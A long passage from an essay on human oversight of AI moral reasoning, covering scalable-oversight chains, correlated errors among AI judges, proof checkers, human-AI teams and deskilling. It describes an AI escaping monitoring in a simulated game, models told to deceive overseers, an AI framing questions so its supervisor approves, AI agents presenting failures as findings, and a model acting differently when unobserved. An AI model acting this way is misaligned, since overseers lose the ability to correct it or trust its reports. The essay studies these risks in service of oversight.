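In a chain, the first overseer supervises a slightly stronger system, which then supervises a stronger one. The chain works only if every overseer succeeds, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each system easier to supervise, but it also adds another point where oversight can fail.

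Suppose a system is 400 points more able than its overseer, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. If overseers win half their games against systems as able as themselves, direct supervision succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. Adding one system halfway between the two raises the chance of winning each game to 24 per cent, but the chance of winning both is only about 6 per cent. Now suppose that overseers win ten games in eleven against their equals. Direct supervision then succeeds half the time, and adding the intermediate system raises this to about 58 per cent. The chain helps only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Likewise, the ladder helps only when judging philosophy is easier than producing philosophy that wrongly impresses the judge.

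The researchers measured ratings in four games. They then estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed if the final system were 400 points more able than the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring an AI in a simulated attempt to escape from a company | 9.4% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Identifying the liar in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
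| Judging a debate | 51.7% |

Debate's large apparent lead is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. More encouragingly for debate, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same.

These are projections, not observed failure rates. The models' general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and spanned only 274 points, so the researchers could not test a gap of 400. They also treated the steps as independent and told the overseen models to deceive the overseer, whereas a philosophical AI might be trying to help. The numbers are weak evidence of how often a ladder of philosophers would fail. The formula is more useful because it shows that adding rungs can make a bad method worse.

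### When the judges make the same mistakes

Adelstein suggests building several different AIs at each stage and trusting them where they agree. They should agree if they are all finding the truth, but they will also agree if they have learned the same mistakes, and current models share a lot of mistakes.

Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

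Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges choosing the better of two responses. To measure what a panel's agreement is worth, they used the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten. If it is 1, they count as one. Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of about 0.21, so they provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

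Much stronger judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose the right response 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than two.

The AI judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges were each wrong on 8 per cent of items independently, both would be wrong on about 0.6 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on nearly 5 per cent, so when one made a mistake, the other would make it too about three times in five. If a supervisor asked the second judge to check the first, it would often confidently endorse the first judge's errors.

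Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key. If all three models reject an answer marked correct in the key, the key could be wrong, and because these judges make so few errors, a few bad labels would noticeably raise the correlation. The problem is worse in ethics, because researchers can't measure correlated errors until they have decided which verdicts are errors.

A panel of more varied judges would be better, but variety is hard to get. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that both kinds made many of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues had more success by adding five weak judges to six strong ones, which doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the weak judges made enough mistakes that a majority vote of the mixed panel was right slightly less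 often than a vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, at 91.5 per cent compared with 93.3.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 per cent, although Llama was more accurate. On a ladder, this bias would favour successors that resemble their graders. They also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker supervisor when the two were less alike, so a developer has two reasons to avoid building every rung from the same family of models.

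Shared moral assumptions would be harder to detect than shared factual errors. Ten models trained only on European books from 1700 would probably agree that slavery was acceptable, but their agreement would mostly reflect the books. Today's models learn from a wider range of writing, but largely the same writing as each other. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find a panel's shared mistakes before relying on its votes. For ethics, people, preferably from several moral traditions, would have to supply those examples before anyone treated the panel's agreement as evidence. They would need to repeat the test whenever a new model joined.

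### Learning to reason where answers exist

In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed a way to find good rules of reasoning without having AIs grade each other's philosophy. People write a rule in ordinary language, such as asking whether one would accept an argument if it helped the other political side, and an AI checks whether a piece of reasoning follows it. Researchers then compare how well AIs following different rules answer questions with known answers, and apply the most successful rules to harder subjects.

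He would keep the rules few and simple, because a long enough rulebook could contain the answers its writers wanted. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it succeeded, the rules would need to be stricter. Ideally, even a superintelligent AI could not defend a falsehood without breaking a rule.

Better rules have already improved some human research. Shulman mentions registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Perhaps half the findings in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the work, whereas registered reports seem to hold up about as often as their statistics would predict. The rule helps because it stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the data.

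This approach should work well on moral disputes that are partly about facts. Shulman's example is the old argument that letting women into a profession would be bad because women did not want to enter it. If that had been true, nobody would have needed to bar them. A model with good rules of reasoning should notice this flaw. It should also be good at estimating how farmed flies respond to injury or what fish farms would use as feed after a ban.

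It is much less clear that the rules would help with the moral premises. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a small model. Training on mathematics problems with known answers raised its score on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on conversations, with another model scoring the replies, raised it to 61.2 and improved the model's mathematics almost as much as the mathematics training did. Using far more questions with known answers, from many subjects, did not close the gap in conversation. So some skill carried over from questions with known answers, but then progress stalled. However, an AI judged the conversations, and a model can be good at conversation without being right about ethics.

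*MoReBench*, which is closer to ethics, found correlations of −0.115 to 0.429 between models' scores for their final answers on moral scenarios and their scores on tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. These results avoid the problem with summarised thinking traces because the test scored what the models told the user. But Zhu and Lazar found that part of the benchmark's original result depended on how its criteria were worded and what they covered, so the weak correlations may partly reflect flaws in the test, and the question of transfer is still open.

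Even if reasoning skill carried over perfectly, a deeper problem would remain, because equally skilled AIs could start from different moral intuitions. Imagine two AIs with identical track records in physics and forecasting. They agree about the probability that flies feel pain, the price of fish feed and every step of logic. One starts from the intuition that only feelings matter morally, and the other that it is also bad to stop a living thing from functioning as its kind normally does. They may disagree about whether a farm that kills insects painlessly does anything wrong, and no result in physics could show which of them is right.

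The same problem affects rules that look neutral, such as preferring simpler theories. Scientists have good reason to follow this rule, partly because needlessly complicated theories tend to predict badly. In ethics, a strong preference for simplicity would favour utilitarianism, which has one basic principle, over W. D. Ross's view that people have several separate duties, such as keeping promises and repairing harm. Whether simpler ethical theories are more likely to be true is itself a philosophical question, which an AI doesn't settle by succeeding in chemistry.

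Adelstein accepts that the plan could fail in this way, but replies that it is about as close as we can get to being sure of the right answers, and that superintelligent AIs might lack some human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem. A commenter on Forethought's site objected that people could also adjust for the differences between subjects, and Adelstein agreed to test the AIs on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. The commenter also wanted to ask whether the AIs' basic methods seem plausible in themselves. Both changes are sensible, but they bring human philosophical judgement back into a plan meant to rely on it less.

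There may also be too few hard tests to identify the best rules. Shulman would like to know whether an AI with only the evidence available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. But once developers train an AI on the answer, they also reveal much of the answer to whether nuclear weapons are possible, so that question becomes a weaker test. Several sets of rules could easily get similar scores but lead to different moral conclusions, and somebody would then have to choose between them.

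People therefore have to choose the rules, the test questions and the moral cases that count as settled. They should make these choices before seeing what the AIs conclude about ethics, for the same reason that journals accept registered reports before seeing the results. Someone who saw the conclusions first could keep adjusting the tests until an AI they agreed with won.

### What a proof checker can certify

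Formal verification has no need of agreement between judges. Consider a short argument about insect farming:

1. Whatever causes needless suffering is wrong.
2. Insect farming causes needless suffering.
3. So insect farming is wrong.

If S means "causes needless suffering", W means "is wrong" and f is insect farming, the premises are ∀x (S(x) → W(x)) and S(f), and the conclusion is W(f). A proof checker will accept this proof, and would accept the same proof if S meant "is practised in France" and W meant "is illegal". The checker's acceptance shows that anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, but it does not show whether either premise is true.

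The choice of symbols can also hide a mistake. Suppose the evidence for the second premise is that larvae writhe when injured, a reaction that might occur without any feeling. If the person or AI translating the argument uses S for both this reaction and felt suffering, the checker accepts the proof. If the reaction gets its own symbol, R, the second premise becomes R(f), and the checker rejects the argument until someone adds the premise that whatever produces this reaction also causes needless suffering. That premise is the most disputed claim in the argument, and using S for both meanings leaves it out.

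Researchers treat translation as a separate task from proof. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a language model translates short everyday inferences into the language of Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, and leaves the proof blank. Each file must compile, meaning that Isabelle can read it, and then pass a check for faithfulness to the original words. Moral words make this second check especially hard, because philosophers disagree about what "needless" or "harm" means.

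Formal work on ethics has still been useful. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes how automated provers helped reveal hidden issues in his argument while it was being translated into Isabelle. Philosophers had been able to read the argument for decades, so this is an advantage of machine checking.

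*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) goes further and uses Isabelle to derive moral verdicts. The system takes as an axiom a version of Kant's rule that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow without contradiction. It can then prove that a given action is wrong and list the facts used in the proof. But the proof can't justify Kant's rule, because the rule is an axiom. The paper claims that Kantian ethics is the most natural theory to automate, not that it is the best one. Being natural to automate would be a poor reason for a government to adopt a moral theory.

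*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) describes a more flexible system. A language model proposes the relevant facts and translates them for a logic program, which then looks for a proof that someone has violated a moral rule. Here, too, the researchers supplied the rules about what counts as a violation, so a successful proof doesn't show that those rules are correct.

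Proof checkers might help most with finding contradictions. A supervisor could enter a set of moral principles and firm judgements about cases, and check whether they can all be true at once. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a checker could certify both a ban on insect farming and a duty to expand it from the same report. If the program finds a contradiction, the supervisor knows that at least one principle or judgement must be rejected, but still has to decide which.

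In mathematics, people can agree on a few axioms and definitions and use them to check thousands of proofs. Ethical arguments keep introducing new premises and using old words in new ways, so someone has to review each argument's premises and its translation into formal terms. An AI could write the first draft of that review, but it might misinterpret "suffering" in the same way as the translation it was checking.

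## What happened to human oversight where AI overtook experts?

In several fields, AI already does the central task better than the best experts. The contributions people made after AI overtook them, and how long those contributions helped, are some guide to what will happen to people who supervise ethical inquiry.

### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov lost much of his advantage because the computers caught both players' blunders.

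From 2005 to 2008, a series of online chess tournaments let people enter with any combination of humans and machines. Two American amateurs won the first, ahead of teams with grandmasters, and Kasparov put this down to their skill in directing their programs. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 team performances with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. The teams took 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the programs when ranked by the average size of their errors. So even in their best years, the teams' lead over computers alone depended on the measure used. By 2017, a program playing alone could win a tournament of this kind, with the best team of humans and computers in third place.

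People stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use chess programs. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes his own contribution in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, programs recommended castling because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards knew that the resulting endgame was a certain draw, and found another move that led to a winning endgame. The programs of the time could not calculate that far ahead.

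Edwards writes that newer programs based on neural networks changed this within about two years. He won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. An earlier champion, Hans Berliner, had twelve more wins than losses. Strong tournaments now regularly end without anyone winning a game. These draws don't quite prove that people add nothing, since two players with equally good help would draw most of their games anyway. But if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, people have almost nothing left to improve.

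People therefore helped chess programs for about fifteen to twenty-five years after Deep Blue, depending on how much time they had for each move. They helped mainly by knowing where the programs went wrong. Someone who supervises ethical inquiry can do the same, for example by watching for the bias towards inaction that Maier's team found in models' advice. That knowledge loses its value when a new model no longer has the fault, and language models are improving faster than chess programs did.

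### When nobody needs an expert to check the proof

Mathematicians have lost one of their tasks more abruptly, as AI systems now solve major open problems and a computer can check that the proofs follow from their premises. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can do this, but argue that solving problems was never the main goal. Famous problems were useful landmarks because solving one nearly always required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If an AI company rushes to announce a solution and moves on to the next problem, people may learn that a statement is true without gaining much understanding.

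Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that these objections "will not age well". He agrees that mathematics is valuable for the understanding it gives, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, which humans proved, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. AI proofs may likewise need many mathematicians working together to interpret them. On either view, people still have work to do after a computer has verified the proof. Neither side offers evidence that people will always do that work better than AI, and the medallists have a professional interest in continuing to do it.

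STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires an author of each paper to show that they understand it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, despite a new limit of five per author. STOC's *Call for Papers* states that all listed authors must be human, and one of them has to explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers may use language models to check correctness, but should not let the models replace their own judgement. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

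A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, and the video is meant to replace that evidence. Governments could use the same test in ethics, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. An official who wanted to act on an AI's report about insect farming would first have to explain the report's argument and answer questions about it. But a person can explain a bad argument well, so passing would show that the official understood the report, but not that the report was right.

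Cryptographers recently had to judge the practical consequences of a correct result. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several of them machine-checked results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The main result was a quantum attack on some of the problems such encryption relies on. Two weeks later, a panel of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

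Their reasoning depended on how engineers had designed the standards. The result concerns how quickly the computation needed for an attack grows as a number in the system, n, gets larger. If a second number, k, stays fixed, the computation grows roughly like n raised to the power of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to carry out the attack on the smallest version of the standards. Someone who knew only that the proof was correct might have thought the encryption was broken.

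The panel expected the attack to improve, so it advised organisations to keep adopting the standards but choose the highest security level they could. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more kinds of encryption, in case one failed. The cryptographers had used AI models to estimate the computing resources the attack would need, so the advice was partly an AI's judgement, and a model working alone might have given the same advice.

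Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, unrelated to the lattice results. A proof could not have settled what to disclose or when, and the companies had consulted the US government closely on both questions.

A minister who receives an AI's report on insect farming also has to work out how its conclusion applies to real farms and laws. The minister's task is harder in one respect, because the cryptographers could take the mathematics as settled and argue only about its consequences, while the minister has to question the moral argument too.

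### When the expert and the machine disagree

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished physics problems supplied by specialists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, gave the right final answer to 49. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the specialists'. On rechecking, the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers to those problems were right.

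The physicists avoided blaming Astra for the specialists' mistakes because they treated disagreement as a reason to check again, and because anyone with the right training can redo a calculation. A philosopher who disagrees with a model about a moral premise should also check again, but may be just as sure afterward.

Chandra and colleagues still think physicists have to choose the problems. In their experience, AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are bad at switching to a simpler question when the first is too hard. They acknowledge that they haven't measured this and that others may have had different experiences.

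Open-ended research is more like ethics, because it has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference submissions. They gave one submission 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

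The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or hand-picked sets of data, gave up on them too early, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, found that none worked well, and argued that no such method could. The author who graded the agent's paper called this a kind of "proof by example".

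AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults, but they listed the most serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The human experts were better at telling which faults were fatal. A philosopher supervising an AI needs the same skill when the AI produces fifty objections and only two matter.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but companies have released stronger models since. The graders had also spent months on exactly the same question, an advantage that few supervisors of ethical inquiry will have. Philosophers could run the same kind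 of test by giving an AI the question of a paper they have finished but not yet published.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

A human expert can find real faults in an AI's work and still make the final decisions worse by overruling the AI when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

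The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

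Most of these experiments used older AI systems, but a trial with GPT-4 fits the pattern. In the trial, reported in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

If the same is true in ethics, a supervisor who overrules a better reasoner will usually do harm. But in most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. Vaccaro and her colleagues found better results when the task was to create something, such as a text, although few of the experiments involved such tasks. This is mildly encouraging for people who choose the question an AI works on and develop an argument with it, instead of just accepting or rejecting its report.

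Breast cancer screening is an example of a better division of labour. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Two radiologists read every scan in the other group. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that it also cut readings by 44 per cent. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent rarer in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

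No group in the trial had its scans read by software alone, so the results don't show how much the radiologists added. They do suggest that people can achieve more when an AI directs their attention to the cases that need it. A ministry could similarly have an AI pick out the riskiest moral arguments for experts to read closely. But developers can train screening software on scans from women known to have had cancer, and there is no comparable collection of known moral mistakes.

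### Losing the skill that oversight needs

Working with AI may also weaken the skills that make people useful to it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that maintains it. Watching is hard too, because even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

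Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it by hand, which their successors would never do. Philosophers who supervise AI today are like those first operators. She added that if a company automates a decision because the machine decides better than the operator, the operator can judge only whether the machine's decisions seem acceptable.

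Recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still did some procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the procedures done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

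The six-percentage-point drop was unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), and busier doctors may miss more. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare their unaided work.

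Some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Supervising an ethical argument is more like these tasks than like controlling the aircraft.

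AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. Chandra and colleagues note that, until recently, some of their 50 problems would have made good first projects for young physicists. An AI can now solve them for a few dollars, so they are useful only as exercises. In philosophy, many students start by finding an objection to a published argument and working out how its author could reply, which is close to what models already do well. Students who hand this work to AI may never learn to tell a serious objection from a trivial one.

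Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Philosophers can do something similar more cheaply by writing and arguing without AI. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely get to practise. On this view, keeping people able to supervise AI will cost more as AI gets better at ethics.

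### How mistakes come to light

People in all these fields can find mistakes in ways that are mostly unavailable in ethics. A chess player who wrongly overrules the computer may lose the game. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that doctors found between screenings, and the physicists could redo their calculations. If the cryptographers have misjudged the attack on lattices, someone may eventually break the encryption. Mistakes in AI research can take longer to find, but other researchers can repeat the experiments.

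Finding mistakes also let people judge how much their oversight helped. Chess players could see from tournament results that human help had stopped making much difference. Researchers knew the right answers, so Vaccaro and her colleagues could tell that people were making good AI systems less accurate.

Suppose an AI writes a report recommending a ban on insect farming, a philosopher approves it, and the government imposes the ban. Suppose also that the ban is a mistake, because the report gave too much weight to the possible suffering of flies. No later event would reveal the mistake, or show whether the philosopher had improved the AI's judgement or made it worse. Governments could therefore keep human supervisors for decades after they had stopped helping, or dismiss them while they were still catching serious mistakes.

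Societies sometimes recognise a moral mistake long after making it, as they did with slavery. Enslaved people helped bring about that recognition by resisting and by describing what had been done to them, which farmed insects cannot do.

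## Does human judgement only track ethical answers, or help to settle them?

Almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, but philosophers disagree about what makes that true. The answer matters for supervision because it affects whether an AI could make human moral judgement unnecessary just by reasoning better.

Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist and don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with a diamond, which would still consist of carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price. On attitude-dependent views, moral facts depend on human attitudes, as the price does, but people can still know them, and any one person can be wrong about them.

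Most such views don't accept people's attitudes uncritically. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Andrea Guardo quotes the philosopher Sharon Street's definition of a reason. On this definition, a consideration is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Someone who swats flies without a thought may therefore have a reason to stop if they already think needless pain is bad and flies turn out to feel it. Realists use reflective equilibrium to look for the right answer, whereas Street thinks the right answer is whatever survives that kind of process.

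Other philosophers think that moral claims only express feelings, or that none of them is true. If either view is right, an AI can't be better than people at finding moral truths, though it could still be better at noticing contradictions and factual mistakes.

In PhilPeople's 2020 survey of philosophers (*Survey Results*), 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, 21 per cent favoured constructivism, the family of views that includes Street's. A plan for supervising AI is therefore risky if it works only when realism is true, or only when it is false.

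If moral realism is true and moral facts don't depend on us, a better reasoner may know more about ethics, as a better physicist knows more about physics. A supervisor's disagreement with the AI would then matter only to the extent that the supervisor was reliable. But everyone, including the AI, could be wrong about such facts, and an AI that learned ethics from human writing could share a mistake with all its supervisors. If moral truths instead depend on what people would endorse, people seem indispensable, because without them there would be no moral truths for the AI to know.

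### Extending a concept to a new case

In a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith gives a reason to care about human attitudes even if this dispute remains unsettled. Much of philosophy is working out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. AIs will have to do a lot of this because they will face decisions unlike any people have made.

One of his examples is whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments. People may disagree because they have different values, or because they extend the same values in different ways. Suppose two people both start from the rule that cruelty is wrong. One judges new cases by how much the victim suffers, and the other by whether anyone takes pleasure in the suffering. They could disagree about the pigs without either of them reasoning badly. There may be no single correct way to extend the rule, but people may still care very much whether an AI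 extends it the way they do. They may also be unable to describe their own way well enough to write it down for the AI.

This is why Carlsmith wants AIs to do human-like philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. Different species might converge on the same scientific methods, so an AI could perhaps learn those without learning much about people. Teaching it human-like philosophy may be more like raising it in a culture. Carlsmith's argument requires only a serious chance that there is no objectively correct way to do philosophy.

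Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at human-like philosophy, and the disposition if it actually reasons that way when it makes decisions. He expects the capability to arrive eventually as AI improves, because a superintelligent AI would know better than people do how they would extend their concepts. He worries more about disposition, since an AI could have the capability and not use it, just as a swindler may understand honesty very well and not practise it.

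A supervisor who reads an AI's essays on ethics learns mainly how capable it is. To learn about its disposition, they would need to see it make real decisions, preferably when it doesn't know anyone is assessing it. An AI that wrote a superb essay on honesty could still apply a different standard when deciding what to leave out of a report.

Carlsmith also thinks people can exaggerate how much philosophy AI safety requires. Nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time without catastrophe, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. An AI that is unsure can often ask a human. Human-like philosophy matters most when the AI can't ask and a mistake could do permanent damage.

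### When asking changes the answer

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, but nobody has worked out exactly what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, while emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. A very capable AI would face this question constantly, because it could predict how people would react to its words much better than advertisers or parents can.

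Sometimes the situation would be too complicated to explain to a human, or there would be no time to ask. But asking can also fail when the human has plenty of time and understands every word. The AI may know that the person will approve if it describes the situation one way and object if it describes it another way, so its choice of description determines the answer.

Suppose an AI wonders whether it would be manipulative to open a report on insect farming with a description of larvae dying in boiling water. It could ask its supervisor, "May I start with an accurate account of how farms kill the animals?" or "May I start with the passage most likely to upset you?" Both questions describe the same opening truthfully. If the AI can predict that the supervisor would say yes to the first and no to the second, it determines the answer by choosing the wording, and the reply gives it no independent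 guidance.

The AI could put both questions to the supervisor, but it would have to choose their order. Putting each question to a different group of people would show whether the wording mattered, but not which answer to follow. So the AI would still need a good idea of what manipulation is, and people would need to have helped it form that idea beforehand.

It can be hard to tell manipulation from good advice even with today's models. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports interviews with people who had discussed a moral dilemma with an AI. One said that the AI "led me to think as if it were murder". Another had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position, so saving five people might be right. Each may have noticed something morally important or merely adopted the AI's framing of the case.

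Carlsmith would leave some hard questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until people have trustworthy AIs to help with them. People need to answer questions about manipulation before then, because those AIs would already be able to manipulate the people they were helping.

### Predicting what someone would conclude

Even if moral truths depend on human attitudes, humans may not be the best judges of them. Buyers determine the price of a diamond, but an experienced dealer may predict it better than any buyer. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if moral facts are facts about our attitudes, they should be easier for an AI to discover, because we can verify what people would care about in other circumstances.

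People can be wrong about their own judgements. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants mostly said an AI's advice had not affected their answers to moral dilemmas, although on average it had. An AI with data on many people's responses to advice might have estimated this effect more accurately than the participants did.

Medical ethicists have debated a real version of this problem. When patients can no longer make decisions, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. According to *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the evidence suggests that relatives and other surrogates are inaccurate, and AI might do better. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to infer a patient's likely choice from data about the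 wider population. Some critics replied that this would not respect the patient's autonomy, because the data would not be about that patient (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*). Personalised versions are meant to address this objection.

All these proposals concern patients who can't choose for themselves. If a competent patient refuses an operation, a doctor can't override her refusal on the grounds that a computer predicted she would agree. Funer and Hempeler (2026) accept that prediction may help when a patient has left no instructions, but they want more investment in AI that helps people work out and record their wishes beforehand. Supervisors could similarly use AI to help them reach their own moral conclusions, rather than to predict what they would conclude.

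The analogy has limits, though. A patient's refusal settles what doctors may do to her body, but not whether the operation would have been good for her, and still less whether a society should farm insects.

Suppose Anna, an official, studies the report on insect farming for a month and concludes that the farms are acceptable. The AI had predicted that she would conclude they were wrong. If the AI was predicting what she would think at the end of the month, it simply made a mistake.

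But perhaps the AI was predicting what Anna would think if she had her facts right. She may have misread a table and believe that farms kill millions of insects a year when they kill trillions. If she rereads the table and changes her mind, the AI's prediction matched what her values implied better than her original conclusion did. An attitude-dependent view can easily allow for this, because her original conclusion did not withstand scrutiny by her own standards.

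The AI might instead have been predicting what she would think after ten years of reflection on every relevant argument. Nobody can check such a prediction now, and it may have no single right answer. If Anna studied animal minds first and farmers' lives second, she might oppose the farms, while the reverse order might lead her to accept them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed, though they did not test people after anything like ten years of reflection. If such differences never disappeared, the AI could correctly predict both outcomes but be unable to tell Anna which to prefer. She would have to choose, and on an attitude-dependent view her choice would help to settle the ethical answer.

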